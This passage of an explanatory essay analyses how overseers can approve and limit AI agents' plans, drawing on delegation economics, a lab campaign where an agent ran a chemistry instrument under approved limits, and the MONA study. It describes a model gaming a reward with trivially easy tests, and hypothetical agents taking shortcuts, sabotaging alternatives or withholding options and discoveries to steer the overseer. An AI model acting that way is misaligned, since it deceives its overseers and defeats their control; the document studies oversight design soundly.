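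The best rule takes one of two forms. The overseer either sets a deadline and invests when it arrives, even if the agent has reported nothing, or sets no deadline and invests only after a good report. With no deadline, the delays end once the agent has become pessimistic enough to want evidence too.

The longer the agent is allowed to learn, the longer investment is delayed after any earlier report. With the parameter values in Escobar and Zhang's figures, a deadline of 2.4 months means that investment follows 1.7 months after a good signal at the very start. Moving the deadline to 4.3 months gives the agent more time to discover a bad project but raises that wait to 2.8 months. Escobar and Zhang conclude that a drug regulator, for whom a bad approval is very harmful, should accept long delays. A company board considering an acquisition that it could partly reverse should set a short deadline.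 In an earlier version of the paper, Escobar and Zhang (2019) find the same trade-off when learning takes the agent a little effort that the overseer can't verify.

Unlike Guo's rule, this one needs the overseer's commitment, which Escobar and Zhang assume. After a truthful report, the overseer knows the project is good and would rather invest at once than wait.

The two models differ in both what the agent wants and who sees the evidence, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of private learning. But in Guo's model, a success that both parties can see immediately earns the agent more time, while in Escobar and Zhang's, the agent has to wait even after a real success. An overseer who wants a limit to loosen as the work succeeds should therefore look for evidence that the agent can't invent. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) describes one way to provide such evidence. In its example, a bank may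 allow a payment only if the customer's balance at another bank is above 1,000, and the payment must equal a quarter of that balance. The other bank signs a statement that the balance is 1,200. The paying bank verifies the signature, confirms that the balance is above 1,000 and calculates the payment of 300 itself. Even an agent under an attacker's control can't change the amount unless it can forge the signature.

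### A laboratory that approves one campaign

In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026) let an AI agent run measurements on a real chemistry instrument under limits that a person had approved once. The agent, which used the language model Claude Opus 5, had to find out which of six oxidants, and in what amount, best turns a simple chemical into an orange dye. It proposed a screen of 24 reactions and four controls, chemists reviewed it, and people prepared the 28 samples by hand. Each measurement, called an injection, runs one sample through the instrument.

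Before the campaign, the agent drafts an approval card that states the objective, the measure of success, the samples it may use, the measurement method, the volume per injection and the maximum number of injections. A researcher approves the card and separately switches on the agent's ability to act. The agent then chooses each injection, interprets the result and decides what to measure next, all without further approval. It can reach the instrument only through software that checks every submission to ensure that the campaign is active, the sample is on the approved list and not already in the queue, the budget has room, and the method matches the approved one.

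The approved terms fit on one card because they leave out what to do after each result. If each injection could only come out as good, poor or failed, a fully contingent plan for 20 injections would need the 1.7 billion instructions calculated earlier. A fixed order of measurement or a named standard optimisation program would also leave the agent no discretion, and either would fit on one line. Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues did not compare their agent with either.

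In the physical campaign, the agent made 465 tool calls, and the software rejected or deferred 12 of them. In one, the agent tried to start a measurement before the researcher had switched it on. Most of the others were duplicates or came when the instrument was busy or its queue was full. The longest stretch without a message from a researcher lasted almost eight and a half hours, during which the agent submitted 13 samples and analysed 16 results. The agent found that potassium permanganate worked far better than the other oxidants, and a separate analysis with the manufacturer's software gave the same result. Three organic chemists judged the agent's identification of the product consistent with the evidence.

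The checks worked, but no request involved an unapproved method or an injection over budget, so the campaign gives little evidence of how they would handle an agent that is trying to get around its limits. Eleven single injections before approval and one blank run also did not count towards the budget, so it covered only 20 of the 32 injections.

The people in charge also bypassed the approval step. About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher asked for every sample to be measured and raised the limit from 20 injections to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the change went straight into the campaign's record. The campaign used exactly 20 injections, so the original limit would have been enough. But a limit protects the overseer only if changing it requires the same approval as setting it.

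Because the agent had to measure every sample, the campaign couldn't test how well it chooses among them. Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues therefore ran 23 simulated campaigns in which the agent received the stored result for each sample it picked. When limited to one or two injections, the agent never identified the best condition. With four, it succeeded in two campaigns out of three, and with eight or more, it always did. It typically reached the best sample at about its seventh injection, compared with an average of 14.5 for a random order. Random order is a weak baseline, and all of these campaigns used the same 28 samples.

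The limit also changed how the agent worked. With 28 injections, enough to measure every sample, it went through them in sequence and reached the best one only at the 21st. This was a single run, but it suggests that a looser budget can make an agent slower to find what the overseer most wants.

The card limits the overseer's loss but guarantees her little gain. The software does not check whether an injection serves the objective, so an agent could pass every check and still spend all 20 injections on samples unlikely to contain any dye. At the 15 minutes per injection assumed in the simulation, that would waste five hours of instrument time.

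*PegasusAI Studio* is more cautious. The system asks the user for confirmation before every job submission, even if the user has turned it off for routine commands. The user can then stop a pointless job, but someone has to be there to answer each time.

### Harm inside the limits

Permitted actions can do harm in combination. The director's agent may need to read customer orders and to post questions on a public support forum. Each permission is reasonable by itself, but together they allow the agent to publish the orders. *Bounded Agents* (2026) proposes a signed authorisation that lists permitted actions, budgets and prohibited combinations. Any narrower authorisation derived from it has to keep all the prohibitions and can't raise a budget. But someone has to identify the harmful combinations first, and an agent with 40 permitted actions has 780 pairs of them and 9,880 groups of three.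 A budget can help without such a list, because it limits the total damage from many small actions.

Some goals can't be written as a check. Software can count injections, but it can't easily tell whether an analysis is honest or a test is thorough. *Toward a Science of Intent* allows for conditions that a system has to infer from natural language or from a model's judgement, and it requires more confidence for more serious actions. A limit based on such a condition makes a harmful action less likely but doesn't rule it out. If a check wrongly passes 2% of harmful requests and its errors are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 50 harmful requests gets through. Because the worst execution is still possible, the limit doesn't raise the guaranteed value as defined earlier, although it may greatly improve the predicted value.

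Limits can also fail in situations nobody foresaw. If a limit blocks a useful action, the agent can ask for an exception. In *Beyond OAuth*, any request that departs from the approved task goes to the user for explicit consent. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) likewise distinguishes the grant that starts a task from an approval, which permits a sensitive operation or widens the grant. Each such request makes the overseer decide again during the task, as staged approval does by design.

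Limits cause a worse problem when they permit an action that has become harmful, because the agent then has no reason to ask the director. Suppose a customer disputes an invoice on Saturday, and the only evidence is among the old files that the approved plan allows the agent to delete. The deletion is within every limit, so the software allows it without notifying the director.

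## Staged approval and how the guarantee adds up across stages

The disputed invoice would have been safe if the agent had had to stop before clearing out old files. By then the director would have known about the dispute, and she could have refused that part of the plan. Staged approval puts a checkpoint of this kind between the parts of a plan, and the work then runs in a cycle:

1. The agent proposes an option for the next part.
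2. The overseer accepts or rejects it under a rule she fixed before the plan began.
3. If she accepts, the agent carries out that part and stops.
4. The overseer sees the result, and the agent proposes the next part.

The rule can depend on results, but the director has to set it before the work starts. For example, she might require a value of 5 for the next part if every record passed its test, and 8 otherwise.

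How much of the one-half guarantee survives depends on how the values of the parts combine. The three results below come from no published paper. Each applies Kleinberg and Kleinberg's Theorem 4 one stage at a time, on these assumptions:

- The overseer keeps to her rule, even when she would later prefer not to, and sees each result correctly.
- Each part is atomic, or she scores it by its guaranteed value.
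- The options within a stage are independent of one another and never worth less than zero.
- The agent proposes an eligible option whenever it has one.

### Stages whose values add

Suppose the agent does three unrelated jobs for the director, one each week. The total value is the sum of the three, and her choice in one week doesn't affect the options in the next. If she applies the median rule each week, she gets at least half of that week's benchmark on average. Averages add, so she also gets at least half of the total benchmark on average, however many weeks there are.

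With two draws a week and a hostile agent, as in the earlier example, she averages 0.423 a week against a benchmark of 0.667. Over three weeks, her total averages 1.27 against a benchmark of 2. If she rejects everything in one week, she loses only that week's value.

She can sometimes do better by making a later bar depend on an earlier proposal. Suppose there are two weeks, and the agent always has an ordinary option worth 1 to each party. Each week there is also a 1% chance that it has a rare option, worth 100 to her and 0.1 to the agent. If she treats the weeks separately, she averages 1 a week whether she accepts everything or only rare options, for a total of 2, about half the benchmark of 3.98.

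Now suppose she accepts anything in the first week, but accepts an ordinary option in the second week only if the agent proposed a rare one in the first. An agent that finds a rare option in the first week gets 1.1 by proposing it and about 1 by hiding it, so the agent proposes it. Her average rises to 2.99, or 75% of the benchmark. To use this rule, she has to know the agent's payoffs and be willing to turn down an ordinary option in the second week when it is the only one available.

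### Stages whose values multiply

In other plans, each part scales the value of the whole. For instance, the value of a sales forecast may be proportional to the share of records the agent collects, times the share it reads correctly, times the accuracy of its model. If the overseer rejects every option for one part, the whole plan is worth nothing.

Under the median rule, even the worst eligible option in a stage averages at least half of that stage's benchmark, counting zero when nothing is eligible. If the stages are independent, the average of the product of their values is the product of their averages. The guarantee over T stages is therefore (1/2)ᵀ of the overall benchmark, which is 12.5% for three stages and about 0.1% for ten.

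The fall occurs because the median rule accepts something only half the time in each stage, so a three-part plan finishes one time in eight. In the two-draw example, the benchmark for three stages is 0.296. Against the hostile agent, the median rule earns 0.075, or 25% of the benchmark, while the lower threshold of 0.414 earns 57%. An overseer who knows enough to set a lower threshold has more reason to do so when one rejection ends the whole plan.

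If she treats each stage separately, the guarantee of (1/2)ᵀ of the benchmark is nearly the best possible. With three stages like the weeks above, each with a rare option, the benchmark is 1.99³, or about 7.9, and any rule that treats the stages separately and doesn't randomize earns her 1. A rule that links the stages might do better, and nobody has shown that (1/2)ᵀ is the best possible guarantee for those rules.

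### Steps that change what can follow

In the weekend move, an early step changes what later steps are worth. Suppose testing a sample instead of every record saves 1 in computing, and deleting the backup saves 1 in storage. The rest of the plan is worth 10 after a full test, 8 after a sample test with the backup kept, and −2 after a sample test with the backup deleted.

If the director scores each step only by its immediate payoff, both savings pass any threshold up to 1. The agent then tests a sample and deletes the backup, which leaves her with 2 − 2 = 0. A full test followed by deletion would have given her 11. Neither step does much harm alone, since sampling with the backup kept gives her 9 and deleting the backup after a full test is harmless.

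Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, produced this pattern in a language model. The model first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned a reward for correct tests, whether or not they covered the problem. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which maximises the sum of the rewards, taught it to write correct tests so simple that trivial code passed them. Its measured reward was high, but its code did poorly on a separate set of good tests.

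Farquhar and colleagues then trained each step on its immediate reward plus the overseer's own forecast of how useful the step would be later. The model earned a lower measured reward but did much better on the separate tests. When the forecast took account of what happened afterwards, the bad strategy could return. They used a small model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, on two-step tasks built to show the problem, and they studied training rather than approval. They also warn that an agent trained this way won't learn good strategies that its overseer doesn't understand.

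An approver can make the same correction by scoring each step as its immediate value plus its continuation value under her own rule. After a sample test, deleting the backup saves 1 but lowers the value of the rest by 10, so she refuses it. After a full test, the deletion doesn't lower the value of the rest, so she allows it. Because she will keep the backup after a sample test under this rule, a sample test in the first stage scores 1 + 8 = 9.

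She finds the continuation values by working backwards. Nothing follows the last stage, so the median rule guarantees half of that stage's benchmark. One stage earlier, a step may have immediate value r and lead to a final stage with benchmark V. Its score is then at least r + V/2, which is at least half of r + V. Applying the median rule to these scores guarantees half of the best score, and therefore at least a quarter of the two-stage benchmark. Each further stage halves the guaranteed share again, so the proven minimum for T stages is (1/2)ᵀ of the benchmark.

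The guarantee is slightly higher when some of the value arrives early. Value that would arrive in the first stage under the best choices counts for a half, value in the second stage for a quarter, and so on. Three stages of equal value therefore guarantee her 29%. The guarantee falls to 12.5% only when all the value arrives in the third stage.

To compute continuation values without knowing the agent's preferences, she can assume that it always takes the eligible step that is worst for her. This works only if the agent knows no more than she does about what later stages will offer. Otherwise, it can choose a step that leads to a stage where it knows the options are poor. The proof also assumes that a rejection ends the plan and leaves her with what earlier steps brought in. As with multiplying values, nobody has shown that the bound is tight.

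### Approving whole plans or several parts at once

If every plan is atomic, the overseer can avoid this decline by approving a complete plan at the start. The one-half guarantee then holds for any number of steps, but it is measured against the best of the n complete plans the agent has assembled, whereas staged approval is measured against the best option at each stage. The table compares two complete three-part plans with two options at each of three stages, where each part's value is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

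| How the parts combine | Best option at each stage | Proven minimum, staged | Best of two whole plans | Proven minimum, whole plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values add | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.78 | 0.89 |
| Values multiply | 0.296 | 0.037 | 0.198 | 0.099 |

Staged approval gives her both a higher benchmark and a higher guaranteed minimum when values add, because she can combine the best parts of different plans. If values multiply instead, whole-plan approval guarantees her more than twice as much as staged approval, even though its benchmark is lower.

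In a third arrangement, the agent proposes several parts together and the overseer verifies each before any work begins. Bechtel and Dughmi (2020), in *Delegated Stochastic Probing*, use the example of a firm that hires a team through a recruitment agency. The firm first announces which teams it will accept, and the agency then examines candidates and proposes a team. A team's value is the sum of its members' values.

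The proof extends the comparison with the gambler, who now considers items one at a time and takes any item that keeps his collection acceptable. An opponent who knows every value chooses the order, and can leave him with the worst acceptable collection that can't be enlarged without becoming unacceptable. An agent that gains from every item will also propose a collection that can't be enlarged, so the overseer does at least as well as the gambler does in this worst case. Her guarantee therefore holds whatever else the agent wants.

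The shares depend on which collections are possible, and later work has raised most of them:

| Constraint on the parts | Bechtel and Dughmi | Best proven since |
|---|---|---|
| Only one part | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Matroid, such as one option per stage | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Matching, such as one worker per shift and one shift per worker | 0.184 | 0.414 |
| A shared budget | 0.086 | 0.414 |

The matching and budget constraints belong to the broad class, described earlier, in which a permitted collection stays permitted when any part is dropped. The share of 0.1098 for that class comes from *Delegated Choice with Combinatorial Constraints* (2025), by Banihashem, Hajiaghayi, Krysta and Shin. Shin explains in *Algorithmic Delegation* (2026) that the mechanism combines a threshold for the collection with thresholds for its members. *Improved Downward-Closed Delegation Bounds* raises the share to 0.414, with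 a proof that relies partly on exact computation. It also proves that a single threshold on the total value guarantees 0.3, and that no rule can guarantee more than about 0.481.

None of these shares falls as the number of parts grows. When values add and each stage takes one option, verifying everything at the start and staged approval both secure the overseer half. But if the parts share a budget, so that spending on one limits what she can choose later, staged approval has only the weaker guarantee, which is about 10% for ten stages of equal value. Verifying everything at the start secures 41% of a higher benchmark, which is higher because it includes knowing every part's value in advance.

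An overseer who decides on each part before seeing the next is in the gambler's position and has no guaranteed share under constraints this broad. An overseer who sees the whole proposal before deciding can also reserve room for parts that the agent would otherwise leave out. *Optimal Matroid Prophets against Almighty Adversaries and Delegation* gives an example in which she may take any two of three items. Two are safe, each worth 1 to her and 2 to the agent. The third is risky. It is worth 1 to the agent, and to her it is worth 12 a quarter of the time and nothing otherwise. If she sets no restriction, the agent proposes both safe items and she gets 2. If she accepts at most one safe item, the agent adds the risky one whenever it is good, and she averages 4 out of a possible 4.75.

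These results hold only if the values of the parts are additive and she can verify them before the work starts. If a later part's value depends on what an earlier part reveals, she can verify only its average value at the start, and she gives up the chance to respond to that information.

Staged approval also requires a new search at every stage. Bechtel, Dughmi and Patel (2022), in *Delegated Pandora's Box*, prove that Kleinberg and Kleinberg's one-half guarantee for costly searches fails once options can have more than two possible values. If both parties bear the search costs, the overseer's share can shrink roughly in proportion to the number of options, even when she needs only one. A fixed share is possible again if she can decide in advance how to split the cost of examining each option, which lets her leave the agent to bear the cost of examining those that look poor to her.

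### Interrupting a plan when something better appears

A checkpoint also lets the overseer drop a plan for a better one. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) proved that this never harms a single decision-maker who follows extended courses of action, which they called options. Suppose a system has estimated, for every situation, the value of continuing its current option and the value of choosing again. If it switches whenever choosing again is worth more, its expected value from every starting point is at least as high as if it had finished every option, and strictly higher wherever there is some chance of a switch.

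The proof compares the two ways of behaving over a single option. They are identical unless the system switches, in which case it replaces the value of continuing with a higher one. Switching once therefore can't lower the expected value, and neither can switching again at each later option.

Sutton and colleagues tested the idea on a navigation task in which each option led straight to one of seven landmarks. The best route that went all the way to each landmark it headed for took 600 steps. When the system could switch options before arriving, it cut the corners and took 474. The shortest possible route took 425, but finding it would have required much more computation.

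The theorem assumes that the policy being interrupted stays the same, but an agent that expects an interruption may change what it does beforehand. Suppose the director's agent is building a forecasting tool, and halfway through she learns how the work is going. The rest of the project is equally likely to be worth 10 or 2 to her, and she could instead buy a finished tool worth 5. A checkpoint raises her average from 6 to 7.5 because she can buy the tool when the work is going badly.

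But the agent wants to finish its own tool. Before the checkpoint, it converts the warehouse's data to a format that the bought tool can't read. This costs her 1 and makes the bought tool worthless. She now continues in both cases and averages 5, which is less than she had without the checkpoint. She could prevent this by forbidding the conversion when she approves the first part. (These figures are invented.)

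### Whether the bar should stay the same

The median rule sets a new bar at every stage, based on what the agent is likely to find. A separate question is whether the principal should become stricter or more lenient as the work goes on. *Experimentation and Approval Mechanisms* (McClellan 2022) studies this question in a model where a company runs drug trials and a regulator decides whether to approve the drug. Both see the evidence as it arrives, but the company bears more of the cost, is at least as keen on approval, and can stop at any time. The regulator commits to a rule at the start and can't pay the company.

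The regulator's best rule changes over time because the company can give up partway through the trials. If she ran the trials herself, or if the company could walk away only at the beginning, she would set one level of evidence for approval and one for rejection and keep both fixed.

For example, suppose the regulator's payoff from approval is 1 if the drug works and -1 if it doesn't, while the company's is 1 in either case. The drug starts with a 50% chance of working, and the regulator approves it only if the evidence raises that chance to 90%. With this threshold, the company gives up if the chance falls to 30%. The chance reaches 90% before 30% one time in three, and approval at 90% is worth 0.8 to the regulator on average, so her expected payoff at the start is 0.267.

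Now suppose that when the chance falls to 30%, she lowers the bar to 80%. The company then continues until the chance is about 21.5%, and 14% of the time the evidence recovers to 80%. Each such approval is worth 0.6 to her, and without the lower bar she would have had nothing. Her expected value rises to 0.325. (These figures are invented but consistent with McClellan's model, with no discounting and no trial costs for the regulator.)

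McClellan proves that the best rule makes this adjustment gradually. The bar stays fixed until the evidence is so weak that the company would otherwise quit. It then falls each time the evidence reaches a new low, by just enough to keep the company indifferent between continuing and quitting. The bar does not rise again when the evidence improves, and if the evidence falls below a certain point, the regulator rejects the drug. Approved drugs that took a long time to win approval are therefore more likely to be bad. In the example, approvals are wrong 10% of the time at the original bar and 20% of the time at the lower bar. McClellan also shows that the same outcome can arise in equilibrium when the regulator can't commit to a rule.

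The bar can rise if the company has private information about the drug at the start. A company that reports optimism may then get a fast track, with a low initial bar. If the evidence falls to a set point, the company can continue, but the bar jumps. A company that has exaggerated its optimism expects to reach that point more often than an honest one does, so the threat of a higher bar discourages exaggeration.

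The argument for a falling bar therefore depends on who pays for the work and who can quit. It may apply to an outside firm that runs its own AI agents at its own expense. When the overseer pays for the computing and the agent works for as long as she tells it to, lowering the bar after bad results only makes her accept worse work.

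## Whether the overseer will stop a plan at a checkpoint

The guarantees for staged approval assume that the overseer keeps to the rule she set at the start. She has to do this only once for a single proposal but again at every checkpoint in a staged plan, and by the later checkpoints she also has half-finished work at stake. In the two-draw example with three stages whose values multiply, an overseer who accepts whatever the hostile agent offers at each stage averages 0.037 instead of 0.075.

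Suppose the director's agent is migrating the company's customer data to a new system, with a checkpoint halfway. In the first half, it can work faithfully or take a shortcut, such as skipping records that don't fit the new format. At the checkpoint, she sees which it has done. The payoffs, which are invented, are as follows:

| What happens | Director | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| The agent works faithfully throughout | 10 | 5 |
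| The agent takes the shortcut and she lets it finish | 4 | 8 |
| The agent takes the shortcut and she stops the work | −2 | 0 |
| The agent takes the shortcut and she has it undone | 0 | 0 |
| The agent takes the shortcut, undoes it and redoes the work properly | 7 | 4 |

Once the agent has taken the shortcut, an overseer who can only stop the work or let it continue will let it continue, because she gets 4 if it continues and −2 if it stops. The agent foresees this and takes the shortcut, which earns it 8 instead of 5. Being able to undo the shortcut doesn't help her, since undoing it would give her only 0. She therefore gets 4 instead of 10, even though she has a checkpoint and sees everything.

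If the agent can redo the work, the overseer will insist on it, because she gets 7 that way rather than 4. The agent would then get only 4 from the shortcut, so it works faithfully and she gets 10. She also gets 10 if redoing the work is impossible but she has bound herself to stop the plan. A promise to stop doesn't lower her payoff when the agent believes it, because she never has to carry it out.

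The overseer can deter the agent even if it isn't certain that she will act. If it expects her to stop the work with probability s, the shortcut is worth 8(1 − s) to it, which is less than 5 once s is above 37.5%. A threat to make it redo the work deters it only if it expects her to follow through more than 75% of the time, because it still gets 4 when she does.

A binding promise to stop the work has a drawback if the agent can take the shortcut by accident. Suppose this happens 10% of the time even when the agent means to work faithfully. The overseer then averages 8.8 if she must stop the work after an accident, compared with 9.4 if she could forgive it and the agent did not exploit her leniency. But if the agent would exploit her leniency, she gets only 4 without the promise.

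Guo's deadline works without a promise to stop because the overseer still wants to stop when it arrives. The migration is harder because the shortcut has made stopping worse for her than continuing.

### Continuing because of what is already spent

When the director lets the shortcut finish, she ignores what she has already spent and compares only what she can still get, so her decision is not a mistake. People often do worse and continue a project because they have already put money into it.

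In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (1985), Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer asked people to imagine running an airline that had spent $10 million developing a plane that radar can't detect. The project was 90% complete when a competitor began selling a better and cheaper one. Of 48 people, 41 (85%) said they would spend the remaining money to finish it. When the scenario had the same competitor but no earlier spending, only 10 of 60 (17%) said they would spend $1 million on such a plane.

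Responsibility for the first decision can have a similar effect. In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), Barry Staw had business students play an executive who divides research money between two divisions of a company. Some chose which division got the first $10 million, and others read that a predecessor had chosen. When the chosen division then did badly, the students who had picked it gave it an average of $13.1 million of the next $20 million, while those who had inherited the choice gave it $9.4 million.

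Both experiments used imaginary money, and neither involved AI agents. But if overseers behave the same way, even the option of redoing the migration may not deter the agent from taking the shortcut. Redoing the migration is better for the director by 3, but it means discarding half the work, which she may have approved herself. The agent takes the shortcut if it thinks the chance that she will insist on a redo is less than 75%.

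### Refusing one proposal and waiting for a better one

So far we have assumed that the director knows whether the work can be redone. The agent will often know this better than she does, and it can stay silent or claim that finishing the shortcut is the only way forward. If she refuses to let it finish, she has to decide how long to keep refusing.

*Full Discretion is Inevitable* (Li, 2023) analyses a standoff between an overseer and an agent. There are several possible projects, and only the agent knows which are available. In each period, the overseer announces which projects she permits. The agent either picks an available, permitted project, which ends the game, or stays silent, and the overseer announces a new set in the next period. She can't commit to what she will permit later. Both parties prefer any project to none. At least one project is always available, and any project may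 be the only one available.

Li calls the agent sufficiently patient if, for every two projects that are adjacent in the agent's ranking, it would rather wait one period for the better one than take the worse one now. With such an agent, the game has only one equilibrium outcome, in which the overseer permits every project in the first period and the agent takes its favourite.

Suppose the overseer begins by permitting only some projects and will have permitted all of them by some known date. In the period before that date, an agent whose favourite project is still forbidden will wait until then. Her restriction in that period only causes a delay, so she would do better to drop it. There can't, therefore, be a date by which the standoff is certain to end. But she can't hold out forever either. The longer the agent proposes nothing, the surer she becomes that it has no permitted project or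 will never settle for one, and the value of holding out falls towards zero. Permitting everything would give her at least the value of the worst project, so she eventually gives in.

In the migration, redoing the work is worth 7 to the director and 4 to the agent, while finishing the shortcut is worth 4 to the director and 8 to the agent. Suppose both options are possible half the time, only redoing is possible a quarter of the time, and only finishing is possible a quarter of the time. If the two sides never agree, the director has the shortcut undone and both get nothing. Li's result applies if the agent is patient enough, which here means that waiting one period reduces its payoff by less than half. In that case, the director permits either option at once and averages 4.75, while the agent averages 7. The agent would get only 5 for faithful work, so it takes the shortcut from the start.

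Applying Li's theorem to a checkpoint in this way is an inference. In the model, picking a project ends the game, so this application treats the second half of the migration as a single step with no further checkpoints. If there were more checkpoints, what the overseer permits now would affect what the agent can do later, and the theorem does not cover that case.

Commitment would help the director a great deal. Suppose each hour of delay reduces what the agent finally gets by 1%. The director could announce that she will permit only redoing for the first 69 hours and anything after that. Finishing the shortcut after 69 hours is worth slightly less than 4 to the agent, so an agent that can redo the work does so immediately. If delay doesn't reduce what the director gets, she averages 6.25, as much as if she knew which courses were possible. Li proves that a sufficiently patient overseer can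 always come close to this benchmark by relaxing her demands slowly enough. If delay reduces what the director gets at the same rate as it does for the agent, she averages about 5.75. In either case, the agent gets about 4 from the shortcut, whichever courses are possible, so it works faithfully from the start.

This schedule fails within an hour unless the director is committed to it. If the agent hasn't chosen to redo the work by then, she concludes that it can't, and she wants to let it finish immediately instead of waiting another 68 hours. The agent foresees this and stays silent even when it could redo the work.

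### Letting the agent make the proposals

Mallick and Teoman (2023), in *The Art of Waiting*, reach a more hopeful result by changing who makes the offers. In each period, the agent proposes one available project or stays silent, and the overseer accepts or rejects the proposal. She can't carry out a project that the agent hasn't proposed. As before, she can't commit to later decisions, and accepting a project ends the game.

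With two projects, one equilibrium gives the overseer almost as much as she could get with commitment, provided that the agent can make proposals frequently. In the migration, that is 5.75 if delay is equally costly to both sides. An agent that can redo the work proposes this at once. An agent that can only finish the shortcut stays silent for 69 hours, proposes finishing and gets her approval. (If she had less reason to think that redoing was possible, the best rule even with commitment might be to accept anything. Here the case in which both courses are possible must be at least two-thirds as likely as the case in which only finishing is.)

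After the first hour of silence, the director knows that finishing is the only possibility, and she would gain by allowing it immediately. But the agent doesn't propose it, because she would take an early proposal as a sign that it could redo the work after all. She would then reject the proposal and expect a better one in the next period. Given that belief, rejecting is in her own interest, so she doesn't need to promise in advance to do it.

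This also explains why the two models give opposite results. In Li's model, an agent that can't redo the work must stay silent when the overseer permits only redoing. Silence is therefore expected, and she can use Bayes's rule to interpret it. In Mallick and Teoman's model, no agent makes an early proposal to finish in equilibrium, so Bayes's rule doesn't apply if one does. The overseer may then draw any conclusion consistent with the agent having that project, including one that makes her stand firm.

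This is a lot to ask of a real overseer, because the early proposal has to convince the director that the agent can redo the work when, a moment before, she was certain it couldn't. In another equilibrium, she accepts everything from the start and averages only 4.75. The result therefore shows that she can do well without commitment if the agent expects her to be firm, but it doesn't show that the agent will expect this.

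For more than two projects, Mallick and Teoman prove the result under three further assumptions. The two sides must rank the projects in exactly opposite order, the payoffs must lie on a straight line, and of any two sets of projects the agent might have, one must contain the other. These assumptions are sufficient but not necessary, since the result also holds in an example that doesn't meet all three. In the example, three projects have (x, y) values of (8, 3), (3, 8) and (1, 9), and the agent is equally likely to have the first two, only the second, or the last two. In the good equilibrium, an agent with the last two begins by proposing the third, which the overseer never accepts. This proves that the agent isn't hiding the first project, because no agent has both the first and the third. The overseer then accepts the second project immediately. An agent with only the second project can't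 prove this and must wait. The overseer's average payoff is about 4.04, compared with 2.33 if she let the agent choose freely.

An overseer may learn something from proposals that neither side wants to carry out, and she can't learn it by announcing what she permits. Mallick and Teoman recommend that a chief executive invite proposals from an empire-building manager instead of issuing restrictions.

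Both models depend on how much delay reduces an outcome's value to the agent, which is hard to judge for an AI. If each hour of delay reduced that value by 0.1% instead of 1%, the wait needed would rise from 69 hours to about 29 days. If delay didn't reduce it at all, no wait would be long enough to distinguish an agent that can't redo the work from one that can but would rather not.

### Keeping an approved plan open so that the agent will disclose more

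At a checkpoint, the agent can also tell the overseer what it has discovered. *Iterated Revelation* (Piermont, 2024) studies an expert who knows of possibilities the decision maker hasn't thought of, and who may keep quiet if revealing them would lead to a worse outcome for the expert.

In one of Piermont's examples, an investor takes advice from a broker. The exchange rate is equally likely to turn out favourable or unfavourable, and there are three assets:

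| Asset | Investor, favourable rate | Investor, unfavourable rate | Broker, either rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 4 |

The investor starts out knowing only about A and C and hasn't thought of exchange rates, so she picks A, which is worth 2 to her on average and nothing to the broker. If the broker tells her about B, she switches to it, which gives her 3 and the broker 2. If the broker also explained that her choice can depend on the exchange rate, she would choose A at a favourable rate and B at an unfavourable one. That would give her 5 and the broker only 1, so the broker says nothing about exchange rates.

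Now suppose she has committed to B unless the broker agrees to replace it. Once she knows about exchange rates, the best contract she can propose that the broker will accept is C at a favourable rate and B at an unfavourable one. This gives the investor 4 instead of 3 and the broker 3, so the broker gains by telling her. (Piermont's text prints A and then C here, but with these payoffs that contract would be worth only 2 to the investor.) The broker does better by revealing things one at a time, because revealing everything at the start would have given the investor 5 and the broker 1.

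Piermont proves that this procedure can produce any outcome that voluntary disclosure can produce. Without the commitment behind it, an overseer can't ensure full disclosure. In an earlier version, *Eliciting Awareness* (Piermont 2023), every proposal stays available and the expert picks from all of them at the end. The abstract of a newer version, *Iterated Revelation*, describes a similar procedure in which the decision maker adds actions to a shortlist as the expert reveals them, and the expert finally chooses one.

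The decision maker also needs a way to choose each proposal without knowing what the expert has yet to reveal. Piermont shows that if she wants to maximize her worst-case payoff, she can propose whichever contract is best for her now among those the expert will accept. Her payoff never falls as the expert reveals more, because she can always repeat her last proposal. The worst case is therefore that the expert has nothing more to reveal, and the contract that is best now gives her the most in that case.

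The same idea could apply to the migration, although Piermont's procedure also ends once the parties settle on a contract. Suppose the agent discovers halfway through that the company could keep most of its old records where they are. If the director would respond by cutting the agent's part of the job, the agent has a reason not to tell her. She removes that reason by promising to keep the approved plan unless the agent agrees to change it.

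The director's promise to keep the plan open conflicts with her threat to stop it, unless the promise holds only while the agent carries out the plan faithfully, so that an agent that takes the shortcut forfeits the plan. A harder case is a discovery that makes the approved plan look bad, such as a legal ban on moving some of the records. Piermont rules this case out by assuming that new information never changes the value of contracts the decision maker already understood. The director could reserve the right to stop the plan after such a discovery, but the agent would then have a reason to hide the discoveries she most needs to hear about.

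### When the agent expects the overseer to learn

An overseer who approves many plans from the same agent learns what the agent can do. The agent may therefore withhold a good plan so that she doesn't expect equally good ones later.

Suppose the agent can do a weekly report in two ways. One is worth 0.9 to the director and 0.5 to the agent, and the other is worth 0.5 to her and 0.9 to the agent. She doesn't know that the better way exists. If she sets a bar of 0.6, the agent can stay silent for ten weeks until she concludes that nothing clears it and lowers it to 0.5. Over 100 weeks, the agent then gets 81 instead of 50, and she gets 45 instead of 90. (These figures are invented.)

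*Regret Analysis of Repeated Delegated Choice* (Hajiaghayi, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2024) studies how well an overseer can learn in this situation. She starts knowing nothing about the agent's options, announces an eligible set in each round and sees what the agent proposes. The paper measures her regret, which is her total shortfall compared with what the best fixed eligible set would have achieved with an agent that doesn't plan ahead.

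If the agent doesn't plan ahead and its options stay the same, the overseer can learn its best option with little loss. For example, she can require each proposal to be slightly better for her than the last. When the agent has nothing left to propose, she knows its best option and can insist on it from then on. Her total regret depends on the number of options, not on how long the relationship lasts.

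If the agent plans ahead and cares about later rounds as much as the present one, the overseer's regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds in the worst case, whatever method she uses. She may lose about as much in the thousandth round as in the first.

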